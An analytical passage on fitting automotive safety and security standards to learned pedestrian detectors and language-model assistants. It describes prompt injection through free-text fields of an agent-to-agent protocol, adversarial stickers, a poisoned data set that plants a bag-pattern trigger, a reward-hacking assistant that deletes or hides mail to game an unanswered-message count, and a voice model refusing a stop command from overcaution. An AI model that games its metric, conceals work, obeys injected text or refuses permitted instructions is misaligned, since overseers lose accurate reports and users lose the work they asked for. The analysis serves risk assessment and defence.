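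Salay and Czarnecki ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and nobody has a complete answer. "A person on foot" excludes wheelchair users and leaves unclear whether to count a child on a scooter or a worker standing in a manhole. A similar case was fatal in March 2018, when an experimental Uber vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, recounts that the system had sensed her and the bicycle but kept changing its classification in the five seconds before the collision. *PCICF* (2025), which presents a method for classifying pedestrian crossings, mentions detection algorithms that ignored a skateboard because it moved faster than the pedestrians in the training data.

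Engineers can still write useful partial specifications. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives an example in which each box may be at most 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. If the smallest box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, the detector's box can measure up to 44 by 110. A test program can check this, but a detector that never produced a box would pass, so engineers need a separate requirement for missed pedestrians. Before the test can run, people must also label each image with the correct box, and they supply the missing definition when they decide whether a bicycle or an umbrella belongs to the pedestrian.

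ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) describes functions with machine learning as driven less by specifications and more by data. According to its clause on verification, which also appears in the identical Indian edition (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the choice of training data and the formula that scores errors during training take the place of a formal specification, so a tester has no individual statements to check.

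Whether a requirement for the assistant can be verified depends on the behaviour it covers. "The assistant shall pay only invoices that the user has approved" is precise, because software can compare each payment with a record of approvals. "The assistant shall answer mail appropriately" has no verifiable version. Many requirements fall in between, such as "The assistant shall do what the user asks", because users' requests are often ambiguous. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (2026) cites CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants in which even leading models consistently resolved such ambiguities in fewer than half the tasks. Newer models may do better, but somebody still has to decide what the user meant before anyone can grade the answer.

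ISO 26262 has never required a complete description of what a function does. In Part 8, completeness is a property of the set of safety requirements. The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* of 2018, excludes nominal performance, and a company may depart from a requirement if it gives a rationale and has the rationale evaluated. This helps with a brake controller, since many of its behaviours have no bearing on safety. It helps much less with the pedestrian detector, because detecting pedestrians is itself the safety requirement. A complete set of safety requirements would therefore have to cover nearly everything the detector does.

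Ordinary software in open traffic is underspecified too. An older emergency braking function might brake whenever a radar echo is strong, close and approaching fast, based on thresholds an engineer chose. Nobody listed every bridge and metal sign that could produce such an echo. ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) to address this problem. Its introduction explains that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". ISO 21448 applies whether or not the software has learned anything, although ISO considers the problem particularly relevant to machine learning.

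An incomplete specification therefore doesn't by itself set learned models apart. But the radar function's rule is written down, so a reviewer can look up the thresholds, calculate that a certain bridge would exceed them, and predict the error before any car drives under it. The reviewer of a pedestrian detector has no such rule to work from.

### Refining requirements over an input space

ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, partly substitutes for the missing definition. It includes a procedure for deriving safety requirements for supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Engineers refine the requirements to manage uncertainty, refine the definition of the input space, limit how often the model's output is insufficient, and design metrics and thresholds.

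Suppose the vehicle-level requirement is that the car shall brake for any pedestrian in its path. The refinement could then go as follows, with illustrative numbers:

1. The engineers describe the images to which the requirement applies, for example by the pedestrian's size, age and pose, the lighting, the distance, and how much of the body is hidden. According to *PCICF*, ISO/PAS 8800 itself mentions size, age and pose as aspects of a sufficiently diverse data set.
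2. They work out which output errors the vehicle can tolerate. At 50 kilometres per hour, with 20 images per second, the car travels about 0.7 metres between images. If the braking distance leaves 3.5 metres to spare, the detector may miss a pedestrian in up to five consecutive images.
3. They choose a metric, such as the share of test drives with six or more consecutive misses, and set a threshold for each region of the input space.

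Engineers now need a limit on errors that follows from the physics of braking, rather than a correct answer for every image. Tests can show whether the detector stays within that limit. But engineers cannot calculate the risk of a long run of misses from the error rate for single images alone. If a detector missed 1 percent of images and the misses were independent, the probability of six in a row would be one in a trillion. In practice, a detector that misses a skateboarder in one image will probably miss the same skateboarder in the next.

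The description of the input space also grows quickly. Five attributes with four values each give 1,024 combinations. TR 5469 suggests combinatorial testing, a technique from ordinary software that covers every pair of values rather than every combination. Sixteen well-chosen combinations cover every pair in this example but at most a quarter of the possible triples, so the tests may never include a small child crouching at night. They also don't help with an attribute that nobody listed, such as the speed of a skateboard. ISO 21448 has a separate clause on evaluating unknown scenarios because it is impossible to determine how much risk remains from a description of the known ones.

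The procedure is harder to apply to the assistant. Engineers can sort mail by language, length, sender and type of attachment, but two messages that match on all of these can contain opposite requests. Most messages also have no single correct reply to use as a label. An attacker will look for text outside whatever space the engineers described. Refinement works best for the assistant's actions, because the engineers can specify the tools, the recipients and the largest permitted payment.

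### Tracing a requirement to a part

Under Part 8, engineers allocate each safety requirement to the item or one of its elements and give the requirement an identifier that never changes. An assessor can use these identifiers to trace "no full braking without a valid reason" down to a particular routine in the code, or to trace the routine back to the hazard it guards against.

For the pedestrian detector, this trail stops at the network. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, note that engineers can state the high-level requirements for a learned component completely and trace them up to the hazards. TR 5469 separates the structure of a model from its parameters, the weights that training produces. Engineers can verify the code that runs the network much as they would any other code. The parameters contain what the network has learned about pedestrians, and in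 complex networks they are often too complicated for people to understand and verify. An engineer cannot trace a requirement such as "detect children as reliably as adults" to particular weights, as they could to a line of conventional code.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain how networks arrive at their outputs, might extend traceability further. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a technique which showed that a steering network had learned to use lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. They also observed that nobody had proved such explanations complete enough for traceability, and that designers used them mainly to improve networks. Researchers have since learned much more about how networks work internally, but finding the part of a network that responds to children would not establish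 that it responds to every child, such as one behind a parked car in the rain.

A developer can write "Ignore instructions in incoming mail" into the assistant's system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the user's request. That sentence is another input to the model, and the weights determine its effect. The requirement looks traceable because it has its own sentence, so it is easy to mistake the instruction for an implementation. A payment limit in the payment tool's code is fully traceable, because nothing in a message can alter the comparison that the code makes.

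### Staying the same between releases

Companies that follow ISO 26262 control which version of each part goes into a vehicle, and they analyse, evaluate and document every change. A test result for one version applies to every car with that version because the software behaves the same way in all of them.

Some learned systems change while they are in use. NASA flew a modified F-15 aircraft with a neural network that adapted during flight, so that the pilot could keep using the normal controls after losing some of the control surfaces. Test results for such a network may no longer apply an hour later. A carmaker can prevent this by freezing the weights. TR 5469 allows only training before release for any AI that could affect a safety function. Freezing the weights guarantees less than it seems to, however, because people often confuse three different properties:

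- A model has fixed weights if nothing changes the trained numbers after release.
- It has repeatable output if the same input always gives the same output.
- It behaves predictably on new inputs if engineers can tell from their tests how it will respond to an input they have not tested.

| Property | Frozen pedestrian detector | Assistant with a frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Yes | Yes |
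| Repeatable output | Yes, on the same hardware and software | Only without random sampling and with identical context |
| Predictable on new inputs | No | No |

A language model with fixed weights can give different answers to the same question. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. A developer can make the software always take the most probable piece, but tiny numerical differences between runs can still change the choice when two pieces are almost equally probable. If an assistant stored a note about the user yesterday, the model also receives different text along with today's question. The assistant can therefore behave differently from one day to the next without a new release, even if its developer has removed all randomness.

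The detector usually has the first two properties, but they do not give it the third. If it misses the skateboarder in one image, it will miss them in that same image every time, in every car that runs the same version. This repeatability helps engineers investigate the error once they find it, but also helps attackers reproduce it.

TR 5469 notes that AI models are often deterministic, even though their output seems random. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, show this most clearly. Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can completely change the output. Researchers have achieved the same effect with stickers on real objects. Sensor noise and hardware failures can also shift the output. A network may therefore give very different outputs for two images that look the same to a tester, so a pass on one is weak evidence about the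 other.

Ordinary software can also surprise its developers, but testers can better infer how it will handle one input from how it handles another. If the code brakes for obstacles closer than 40 metres, they can test at 39, 40 and 41 metres and skip the other distances, because they can see in the code that it treats 25 metres the same way as 39. TR 5469 attributes this efficiency to a correspondence between the structure of the problem and the structure of the program. Most models that learn from data lack this correspondence. Testers can instead estimate an error rate from a large sample, but Ladkin describes such statistical methods as controversial for safety-related software. An error rate also describes typical inputs, and an attacker has good reason to choose unusual ones.

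A model can perform worse over time even if nobody changes it. In data drift, the inputs become less like the training data, for example because a replacement camera records colours slightly differently or because electric scooters have become popular. In concept drift, the correct answer for the same input changes. TR 5469 gives the example of a machine that now runs faster, so a distance that used to be safe for the operator no longer is. The developer of an assistant also faces changes to the model itself, since a supplier may update it.

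### Limiting damage through interfaces

An interface specifies what one part may send to another. On a car's CAN bus, a message has an identifier and a few fields, each with a fixed meaning and range. An attacker who controls the speed sensor can report a false speed, but cannot use the speed field to unlock the doors, because the receiving unit treats any value in that field as a speed. Analysts rely on this when they draw the item's boundary and list how a compromised part could affect the others.

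The detector's output fits this pattern. It returns boxes and confidence values, and the software that receives them can reject a box with impossible dimensions. Even when the detector is wrong about a pedestrian, it cannot send a steering command. Its input is much more open, because anyone who can put an object in front of the camera can influence it without access to the vehicle. An image that contains a sticker is still a valid image, so a check of the data format won't reject it.

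The assistant's input interface offers very little protection. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* observes that the TARA comes from work on deterministic systems with well-defined interfaces. It then examines Agent2Agent, a Google protocol that lets an in-car assistant exchange messages with other AI agents, for example to reserve a table. The protocol authenticates the sender but not the content. One message field accepts any text, and descriptions and status messages are similarly unrestricted. This text enters the model's context window, the text that the model processes at one time, with the same status as a request from the driver. A restaurant's agent could therefore send an instruction in a field meant for opening hours.

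This removes the separation between data and commands that makes the speed field safe. Neatly labelled fields may even increase the risk, because developers may skip checks they would apply to user text.

The output interface can remain strict. If an in-car assistant can operate only the climate control, windows and lights, no text can make it apply the brakes through those tools. This protection depends on conventional code that checks each tool call. It weakens as the developer adds tools, especially tools that accept open text, because an assistant that can send messages can pass an instruction to another assistant.

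### Repairing one weakness at a time

When engineers find an error in the radar braking function, they locate the threshold responsible, change it, analyse which other functions use it and repeat the relevant tests. According to TR 5469, safety engineers also usually design protective measures that don't interfere with each other, so they can verify each measure separately.

A learned model rarely allows this. Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector add thousands of images of skateboarders and retrain it. Training adjusts the weights to all the images together, so it may also change how the detector responds to cyclists or to children who run. TR 5469 warns that data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against others, and that engineers cannot be certain how such data influence the trained model or test that influence separately for each risk. An impact analysis of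 the new version would have to list everything the detector does, and the engineers would have to repeat all the tests.

Repairs to the assistant can have similar side effects. A model trained to ignore instructions in email may also ignore a colleague's request to confirm a meeting, which the user wanted it to handle. Changing the system prompt is quicker and doesn't change the weights, but the new wording can affect answers on any subject.

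Ordinary software has regressions too, and some old programs are so entangled that engineers avoid changing them. But engineers can still read the dependencies in the code and restructure it. With a learned model, they find the side effects of a change mainly by testing, which covers only the behaviour they thought to test.

The practical answer is to make repairs outside the model, and Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki suggest three ways to do this. Engineers can filter the output using facts that are always true, for example by rejecting any "pedestrian" taller than nine feet. They can run two detectors with different models and training sets and treat disagreement as a sign of error. They can also define a safety envelope, which is a set of behaviours known to be safe, and restrict the model to it. Each measure is separate software that engineers can specify, test and change in the usual way.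 But none of these measures would have found the skateboarder if both detectors had learned from data without skateboards.

### How TR 5469 classes AI technology

TR 5469 turns these difficulties into a classification with two scales. One scale, the technology class, depends on how far existing safety standards apply:

- In Class I, engineers can develop and review the technology with existing functional safety standards.
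- In Class II, the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- In Class III, no known set of properties and methods reduces the risk sufficiently.

Calling a component "AI" does not determine its class. A simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer set by hand can belong to Class I. One component can also contain elements of several classes. The software library that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

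The other scale, the usage level, describes what the AI does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works in a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works in a safety-related system without making such decisions, for example in diagnosis |
| B1 | Helps only during development, but the resulting function can decide automatically |
| B2 | Helps only during development, and the resulting function cannot decide automatically |
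| C | Has no part in the safety function but can influence it indirectly |
| D | Has no part in the safety function and, because of strict separation, no influence on it |

At level D, engineers can use existing risk-reduction methods for any class of technology, and the model may continue to learn in use. At all other levels, Class I technology needs only the existing methods, Class II needs additional ones, and TR 5469 gives no solution for Class III.

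The pedestrian detector in an emergency braking function is at level A1. Its developers have a reasonable case for Class II rather than Class III if they can show a well-described input space and limits on output errors, as in ISO/PAS 8800. An assistant that decides which alarms from a hospital ward to forward would also be at A1, but Class III seems more appropriate because its developers would struggle to say which properties of open text keep patients safe. They could instead have a conventional program forward every alarm and let the assistant write only the summaries.

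Developers who move the AI out of the safety function in this way may be tempted to claim level D too easily. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that predicts how leaking gas will spread and shows the prediction to operators. A separate emergency shutdown runs on conventional logic, so the design puts the AI at level D. But operators who trust the prediction may act earlier or later than they otherwise would, which changes how often the shutdown has to intervene. TR 5469 gives an AI technique with this effect as its example of level C. On that reading the system belongs at C, where the model is no longer allowed to learn in use. The hospital alarm summaries raise the same question if nurses read only those.

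TR 5469 gives non-binding guidance, although Ladkin points out that courts may still treat it as evidence of good practice. Ladkin mainly criticises the structure that TR 5469 assumes. In the wording Ladkin quotes, a conventional algorithm consults a learned model as an oracle and produces a prediction. The adaptive controller in NASA's aircraft did not fit this structure, because it sent commands to the aircraft and received the results through the sensors. Ladkin excludes language models from the analysis, but an assistant with tools has a similar loop. It sends a message, reads the reply and acts again, so a developer who analyses only single answers would miss errors that build up over several steps. BSI says the related ISO/IEC TS 22440 series includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of AI systems.

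### Which analysis steps rest on each premise

The severity, exposure and controllability ratings in a HARA and the impact rating in a TARA don't depend on how the detector works, so none of the five premises affects them. The premises matter in the steps that connect these ratings to the system's internals.

| Premise | Pedestrian detector | Language-model assistant | HARA and later safety work | TARA and later security work |
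|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written behaviour | Weakens to error limits over a described input space | Fails for most text, holds for tool actions | Listing malfunctions, refining safety goals | Item definition, cybersecurity goals |
| Traceability | Fails inside the network | Fails inside the model | Allocating requirements and their ASIL | Allocating protective measures to parts |
| Same behaviour between releases | Holds with frozen weights | Weakens through sampling and memory | Reusing test results | Keeping feasibility ratings valid |
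| Interfaces | Weakens for images, holds for output | Fails for incoming text, holds for checked tool calls | Separating parts with different ASILs | Item boundary, assets, attack paths |
| Local repair | Fails inside the network | Fails inside the model | Changing a safety measure | Reducing a risk, reassessing it afterwards |

Neither system allows traceability or local repair, at least inside the model. Engineers can limit the consequences by treating the model as a single part and placing the measures they need to trace and repair outside it. The assistant also lacks a specified interface for incoming text. This is more serious for the TARA than for the HARA, because analysts find attack paths by working out what each part can send to the next, and the text sent to the assistant can contain almost anything.

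Written behaviour and constancy mostly weaken rather than disappear, and freezing the weights restores constancy for the detector. But engineers still cannot use a passed test to draw conclusions about the next, slightly different input, as they normally can when a system is constant. This is true of both systems, and it removes much of the evidence that would normally support an ASIL D requirement.

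The lack of a written specification also causes trouble at the start of the HARA, where a malfunction means a departure from the design intent. If nobody wrote down whether a skateboarder counts as a pedestrian, engineers can agree that missing the skateboarder is dangerous and still disagree about whether the detector malfunctioned.

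## Fault, insufficiency, attack and misalignment: sorting a model's errors

Suppose a car with a learned pedestrian detector hits a skateboarder. The camera may have failed, the detector may never have learned to recognise skateboarders, or somebody may have tampered with the training data. The cause determines which standard applies, which team investigates and what counts as a repair. If the car also carries out spoken orders through a language model, a fourth possible cause is that the model acted against what people wanted from it.

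### Four sources of harm

The introduction to ISO 21448 assigns causes of hazardous events to the standards that address them, and the first three rows of the table below do the same. It lists functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms separately, but assigns them to ISO 21448 too. ISO/PAS 8800, published two years later, adds value alignment, which concerns whether a system behaves as people want it to.

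| Source of harm | Defining feature | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A part departs from its design intent | ISO 26262 | A memory fault corrupts the detector's weights |
| Functional insufficiency | Nothing has broken, but the specification or performance falls short | ISO 21448 | The detector ignores a skateboarder |
| Attack | Somebody acts deliberately to cause the harm | ISO/SAE 21434 | Somebody designs a sticker that makes a parked van look like empty road |
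| Misalignment | The model's behaviour conflicts with human values or intent | ISO/PAS 8800 | An assistant deletes unread mail to keep the inbox short |

The definition of an attack depends on people. According to ISO/SAE, an attacker is a "person, group, or organization".

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers malfunctions and insufficiencies, so it overlaps with the first two rows of the table. It covers value alignment only briefly. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard's definition of value alignment, which requires a system to act in line with both human values and "the expected human intent of the system". These requirements can conflict, for example when a driver clearly intends the car to run a red light but other road users would object. The definition also leaves open whether the driver's intent or the manufacturer's takes priority.

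Feakins and colleagues list five measures that ISO/PAS 8800 suggests: adversarial testing, an ethical framework, value specification, reward modelling and robustness testing. For a language model, value specification can mean a system prompt that describes how the model should behave. Reward modelling means training the model towards outputs that people have rated highly. A carmaker that buys a finished model can write a system prompt but usually has no control over the training. The five measures shape or test a model's behaviour, but they don't include a scale for rating how serious a particular misalignment would be, like the severity scale used for crashes.

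### Why one weakness can fall under several standards

ISO 21448 acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, which engineers introduce by mistake during development. It separates the two because they require different measures. The distinction is therefore partly a matter of convenience, and one could classify a detector's failure to recognize skateboarders as either.

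A network's sensitivity to small changes in an image can be both an insufficiency and a security vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes the attack mathematically. Let x₀ be an image of a stop sign that the network f labels correctly as y₀. The attacker looks for an image x that differs from x₀ by at most a small amount ε, written ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, and that the network mislabels, so that f(x) ≠ y₀. In a targeted attack, the network must also give a particular wrong label, such as a speed limit.

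Rain, dirt and sensor noise also produce images within this range. A safety engineer wants to know how many of them the network misreads, while a security engineer wants to know whether an attacker can find even one. Suppose the network misreads one in ten million of these images, and noise selects among them at random. At 20 images per second, a camera would have to film stop signs for an average of about 139 hours before the network made an error. An attacker who knows the network's weights can calculate which changes push it towards an error. A weakness that is minor in the safety analysis can therefore be serious in the security analysis.

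An insufficiency can also go unnoticed in a component with a low safety rating. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues that AI components rated QM, which have no ASIL, can still contribute to SOTIF hazards. Language models' errors can be hard to classify at all. Feakins and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether hallucination, in which a model confidently produces false statements, is an alignment problem, a technical one or both.

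In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) draw a different distinction, between risks from an open environment, which affect any automated vehicle, and risks specific to AI, such as wrong labels and gaps in the training data. The skateboarder involves both kinds of risk, so the engineers need to improve both their description of the road and their data. Nolte and colleagues add that ISO/PAS 8800 requires a traceable link between system-level and AI-specific safety but gives no method for making one.

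### A joint workflow for camera perception

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, try to connect a network's weaknesses to both vehicle-level analyses. They consider a car at automation level 3 or 4 and run a HARA and a TARA side by side in six steps:

1. They define one item for both analyses, a neural network module that receives camera images and sends detected objects, or a labelled map of the image, to the planning software.
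2. For the HARA, they examine how each limitation of the network could impair its reading of the scene. For the TARA, they identify assets, their security properties and the corresponding security goals.
3. They describe hazards and threat scenarios.
4. They rate severity, exposure and controllability for the hazards, and impact and feasibility for the threats.
5. They turn these ratings into an ASIL or a risk level.
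6. They set safety goals for the hazards and decide how to treat the security risks.

The five limitations come from a taxonomy that Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger published in 2020. Some originate in the training data and may improve with better data, while others follow from how neural networks work.

| Limitation | Meaning | Hazard in the HARA |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Poor results on scenes unlike the training data | The car misses an object in unfamiliar conditions and collides with it |
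| Efficiency | Heavy demand for computing power | The car brakes or steers too late |
| Explainability | Developers cannot follow how the network reaches its output | Failure modes stay hidden during operation |
| Plausibility | High confidence in impossible results, such as a pedestrian floating in the air | False obstacles trigger wrong manoeuvres |
| Robustness | Errors after small changes to the input, including deliberate ones | Crafted input causes a crash or a missed detection |

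Pavlitska and colleagues rate controllability as C3 for efficiency, explainability and robustness because the driver cannot override the system in time, does not know about the malfunction, or is not available as a fallback at level 4 and above. They rate it as C2 for plausibility because the driver may be able to regain control.

For the TARA, they define six assets and keep three: the integrity of sensor data, the behaviour of the network, and the perception outputs. They leave out the runtime environment, the configuration and calibration data, and the pipeline for training and updating the model because, they argue, the limitations do not affect these directly. They rate risk as low, medium or high instead of using the 1 to 5 values in ISO/SAE 21434.

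| Limitation | Threat | Feasibility | Risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Unseen object causes the model to fail | Medium: rare input | High | Augment the data, detect unfamiliar input |
| Generalisation | Shift in the data leads to missed detections | Medium: rare input | High | Estimate uncertainty, retrain |
| Efficiency | Fast-changing scenes slow perception | Medium: hard to exploit | Medium | Speed up the model, schedule computing time |
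| Efficiency | Late output affects planning | Low: internal issue | Low | Accept and monitor |
| Explainability | Attacker causes errors that lack of traceability hides | Medium: traceability gap | Medium | Add explanations and logs |
| Plausibility | Attacker inserts an object that makes no sense in the scene | Low: detectable if monitored | Medium | Add plausibility constraints |
| Robustness | Attacker places a crafted object in the scene | Medium: physical access | High | Train for robustness, detect attacks |
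| Robustness | Attacker poisons the training data | High: easy injection | High | Monitor the data set |
| Robustness | Sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | Medium: physical proximity | High | Physical robustness, adversarial training |

Generalisation and robustness have the highest risk levels. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based all the ratings on their own judgement, without incident data or a check by several experts. They present the analysis as a way to find areas that deserve closer study, and the tables are better suited to that than to deciding how much protection to build.

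The choice of item is also questionable, because in both automotive standards an item implements a function at vehicle level, and a perception module on its own does not brake or steer. The same false obstacle could cause full braking in one car and a warning sound in another. A manufacturer would have to specify which driving function uses the module's output before it could use an ASIL from this analysis.

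### Can a limitation matter more for security than for safety?

Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that a limitation's importance depends on whether the analyst considers safety or security. Their main example is plausibility, whose safety impact they consider relatively low. They consider the security risk higher because an attacker could insert an object that makes no sense in the scene but looks convincing to the network. The car might then act on it without triggering its usual safety responses.

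The mechanism is credible. A network's accidental reports of a floating pedestrian may be rare, and the planning software can discard one that lasts for only one image. An attacker can keep the false object in view for longer and place it where a sudden manoeuvre is dangerous.

The ratings give weaker support. An ASIL and a security risk level have no common unit, so the tables cannot show which is higher. Within the TARA, plausibility ranks below generalisation and robustness. It also ranks lower in the HARA, partly because its C2 rating assumes a driver who can regain control, while the C3 rating for robustness assumes that no driver is available. If both ratings were for the same driverless car, plausibility would also receive C3. By Schildbach's sum, this would raise its ASIL by one level wherever C2 had already given an ASIL below D.

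The feasibility rating for plausibility is low because the attack is "detectable if monitored", and the recommended treatment is to add plausibility constraints. If the car doesn't have such monitoring yet, the low rating depends on a protective measure that hasn't been installed. The security risk might be higher if the rating left out that measure, which would support the finding.

### Threats without an attacker

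Four of the nine threats in the ratings table need no attacker: the unseen object, the shift in the data, the fast-changing scenes and the late output. In an earlier table of threat scenarios, Pavlitska and colleagues describe an attacker who deliberately puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car or uses flickering lights to slow the network down, but they leave the attacker out when they rate the threats.

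This affects the feasibility ratings. "Rare input" describes how often an object appears on the road, which resembles exposure in the HARA. It doesn't describe an attacker's effort, since someone who wants a rare object on the road only has to bring one. "Internal issue" doesn't describe that effort either. A delay that arises only inside the computer, and that nobody outside can cause, belongs in the safety analysis.

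The HARA contains the opposite mistake. Its robustness hazard is the misclassification of adversarial input, which somebody has to craft. A hazard suited to the safety analysis would name a natural cause, such as glare, snow on the lens or a worn road marking. Its exposure would be the share of driving time in which these conditions occur.

Analysts can tell a hazard from a threat by removing the person from the description. If the event can still happen unchanged, it is a hazard. They should keep a threat entry for it only if a deliberate action makes the event more likely, more harmful or easier to repeat. For example, an unseen object stays in the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) if the entry describes somebody placing it just beyond a bend.

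### Does the joint analysis count the same risk twice?

Each of the five limitations appears in both analyses. This is not in itself double counting, because a limitation is a property of the network that can start several separate chains of events. Suppose that, across a fleet, unfamiliar objects encountered by chance would cause three crashes a year, and unfamiliar objects placed on purpose would cause one more. A company that left out either entry would underestimate the total of four.

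Crashes are counted twice when the hazard and threat entries overlap. If the hazard entry covers the three accidental crashes, and the threat entry covers all four because its wording doesn't mention an attacker, the total appears to be seven. The company might then spend too much on generalisation and too little on a weakness that appears in only one list. Ranking limitations by how often they appear in the tables would cause a similar error, because robustness has three threat entries and plausibility only one, and an analyst could easily have divided the threats differently.

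A joint analysis can show whether a measure works for both safety and security. The safety goal for generalisation is reliable detection in diverse and unfamiliar scenes, and the treatments for the corresponding security threats include more varied data, so one retraining project could serve both. Other measures may work for one and fail for the other. For example, a car can slow down when its network assigns low confidence to an unfamiliar object. This helps when the object is there by chance, but an attacker can look for an object that the network misreads with high confidence.

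Yan and Yin describe a defence called randomised smoothing that works against accidental and deliberate changes alike. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the most frequent label as its answer. With high probability, that answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent label, and p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of any other. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 99 percent and p₂ = 1 percent, R is about 1.16.

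The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel's colour values. If colour values run from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, a change of size 1.73. The guarantee therefore covers faint noise from any source, but not a high-contrast sticker across hundreds of pixels, which is far outside its range. A team that recorded the safeguard under "robustness" in both analyses without checking this range would credit it with stopping an attack it cannot stop.

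The workflow does less to find combinations of causes. Pavlitska and colleagues call for assessments that capture how failures spread between safety and security, but their tables present the two analyses side by side, with neither using the other's results. Trentinaglia and colleagues go further by searching for minimal cut sets.

### A defaced road sign

A car could fail to recognise a stop sign because the sign has faded in the sun, because a football fan has put a club sticker on it, or because somebody has added a sticker with a pattern calculated to make networks classify it as a speed limit sign.

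The faded sign falls under ISO 21448, which covers the influence of the vehicle's surroundings, including weather and passive infrastructure such as signs. The third sign is an attack under ISO/SAE 21434, and ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. The second sign fits ISO 21448 better, because the football fan acted deliberately but did not plan to harm anybody through a car's perception. An investigator with a photograph may be unable to tell the second case from the third, because they differ in what the person intended.

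The analysts don't have to settle this in advance. They can record the event once, as "the car does not stop at a stop sign", and attach all three causes to it. They estimate how common faded and casually defaced signs are, and they rate the effort needed to produce the calculated sticker. They rate the sticker separately because an attacker can choose a busy junction and put the same sticker on many signs.

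Listing the causes together also helps engineers choose a remedy. More training images of faded signs would help with the first sign and possibly the second, but an attacker could calculate a new pattern for the retrained network. Comparing the camera's result with a map of known stop signs helps in all three cases, as long as the map is up to date and attackers cannot easily alter it.

### Poisoned training data found after an accident

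Suppose somebody adds manipulated images to a data set before a supplier trains the pedestrian detector on it. From these images, the network learns to ignore anyone who carries a bag with a certain pattern. The detector passes its tests because the test images contain no such bag, and two years later a car hits a person carrying one.

At first, the engineers know only that the detector missed a pedestrian. They find no broken part, so they classify the accident as a functional insufficiency, add images of people with bags, and retrain. If the manipulated images are still in the data set, the new version may keep the weakness. Months later, somebody discovers the manipulation, and the engineers reclassify the accident as the result of an attack, although nothing about the crash or the detector in that car has changed.

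Other causes would have produced the same observable behaviour. The data set might have contained too few people with bags, which is an insufficiency, or a careless worker might have labelled those people as luggage, which is a systematic error in development. The engineers can distinguish these causes only if they have kept the training data and know where each part came from.

ISO/SAE defines a cybersecurity incident as a situation in the field that "can involve vulnerability exploitation", so a company need not prove an attack before it starts to investigate. It can treat an unexplained, repeatable miss as a possible incident and check where the training data came from before it retrains the model. If it finds manipulated images, it also has to examine every other model trained on the same data. An engineer who suspects an ordinary gap in the data would have less reason to do this.

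Pavlitska and colleagues rate poisoning as the most feasible of their nine threats, but the assets they left out of their workflow include the training pipeline, through which the manipulated images enter. They record the damage under "network behaviour" and recommend monitoring the data set. Analysts who kept the pipeline as an asset would also ask who can add images to it, who checks the labels, and who can replace the finished weights.

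### A model that pursues a goal nobody set

The hardest case to classify involves neither a fault nor an outside attacker. A developer trains an assistant by rewarding it for leaving few messages unanswered. The assistant learns to delete difficult messages, and when the developer blocks deletion, it moves them to a folder that is excluded from the count. Here, a model pursues a goal if its actions keep leading to the same outcome when circumstances change. Analysts can observe this without deciding whether the model has desires.

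Behaviour that conflicts with intent can already occur in simple settings. In tests of voice control for vehicles, Feakins and colleagues found that one model refused an instruction to stop. They attribute the refusal to excessive caution rather than to a goal of the model's own. They also cite work from 2023 in which further training on apparently harmless data, such as mathematical symbols, changed a model's behaviour in unintended ways.

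ISO 21448 comes closest to covering the deleted mail, at least in principle. The reward was an incomplete specification, and the standard's examples of hazardous behaviour without a fault include unexpected decisions by an algorithm and differences from what people expected. But its method is to look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual object. These conditions do not change in response to a fix, whereas the assistant found another way to the same result once the developer had blocked the first, as an attacker might.

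Taken literally, the standard does not allow a model to be the attacker in a TARA, because a model is not a person, group or organisation. A company that analyses its own assistant can extend the definition to include the model, and much of the method still works. Assets and damage scenarios stay the same, since a wrongly paid invoice costs the same whoever caused it. Analysts can trace which tools and permissions would let the model reach each asset, and use published threat lists for AI agents to find paths they have missed.

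The method fails at the feasibility rating. Common rating schemes are based on the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need. The assistant is already inside the item, with valid credentials, descriptions of its tools and permanent access, so most paths that use only its permitted tools would receive a high feasibility rating. The risk value then reflects only the impact and no longer helps analysts choose between two paths that would do equal damage.

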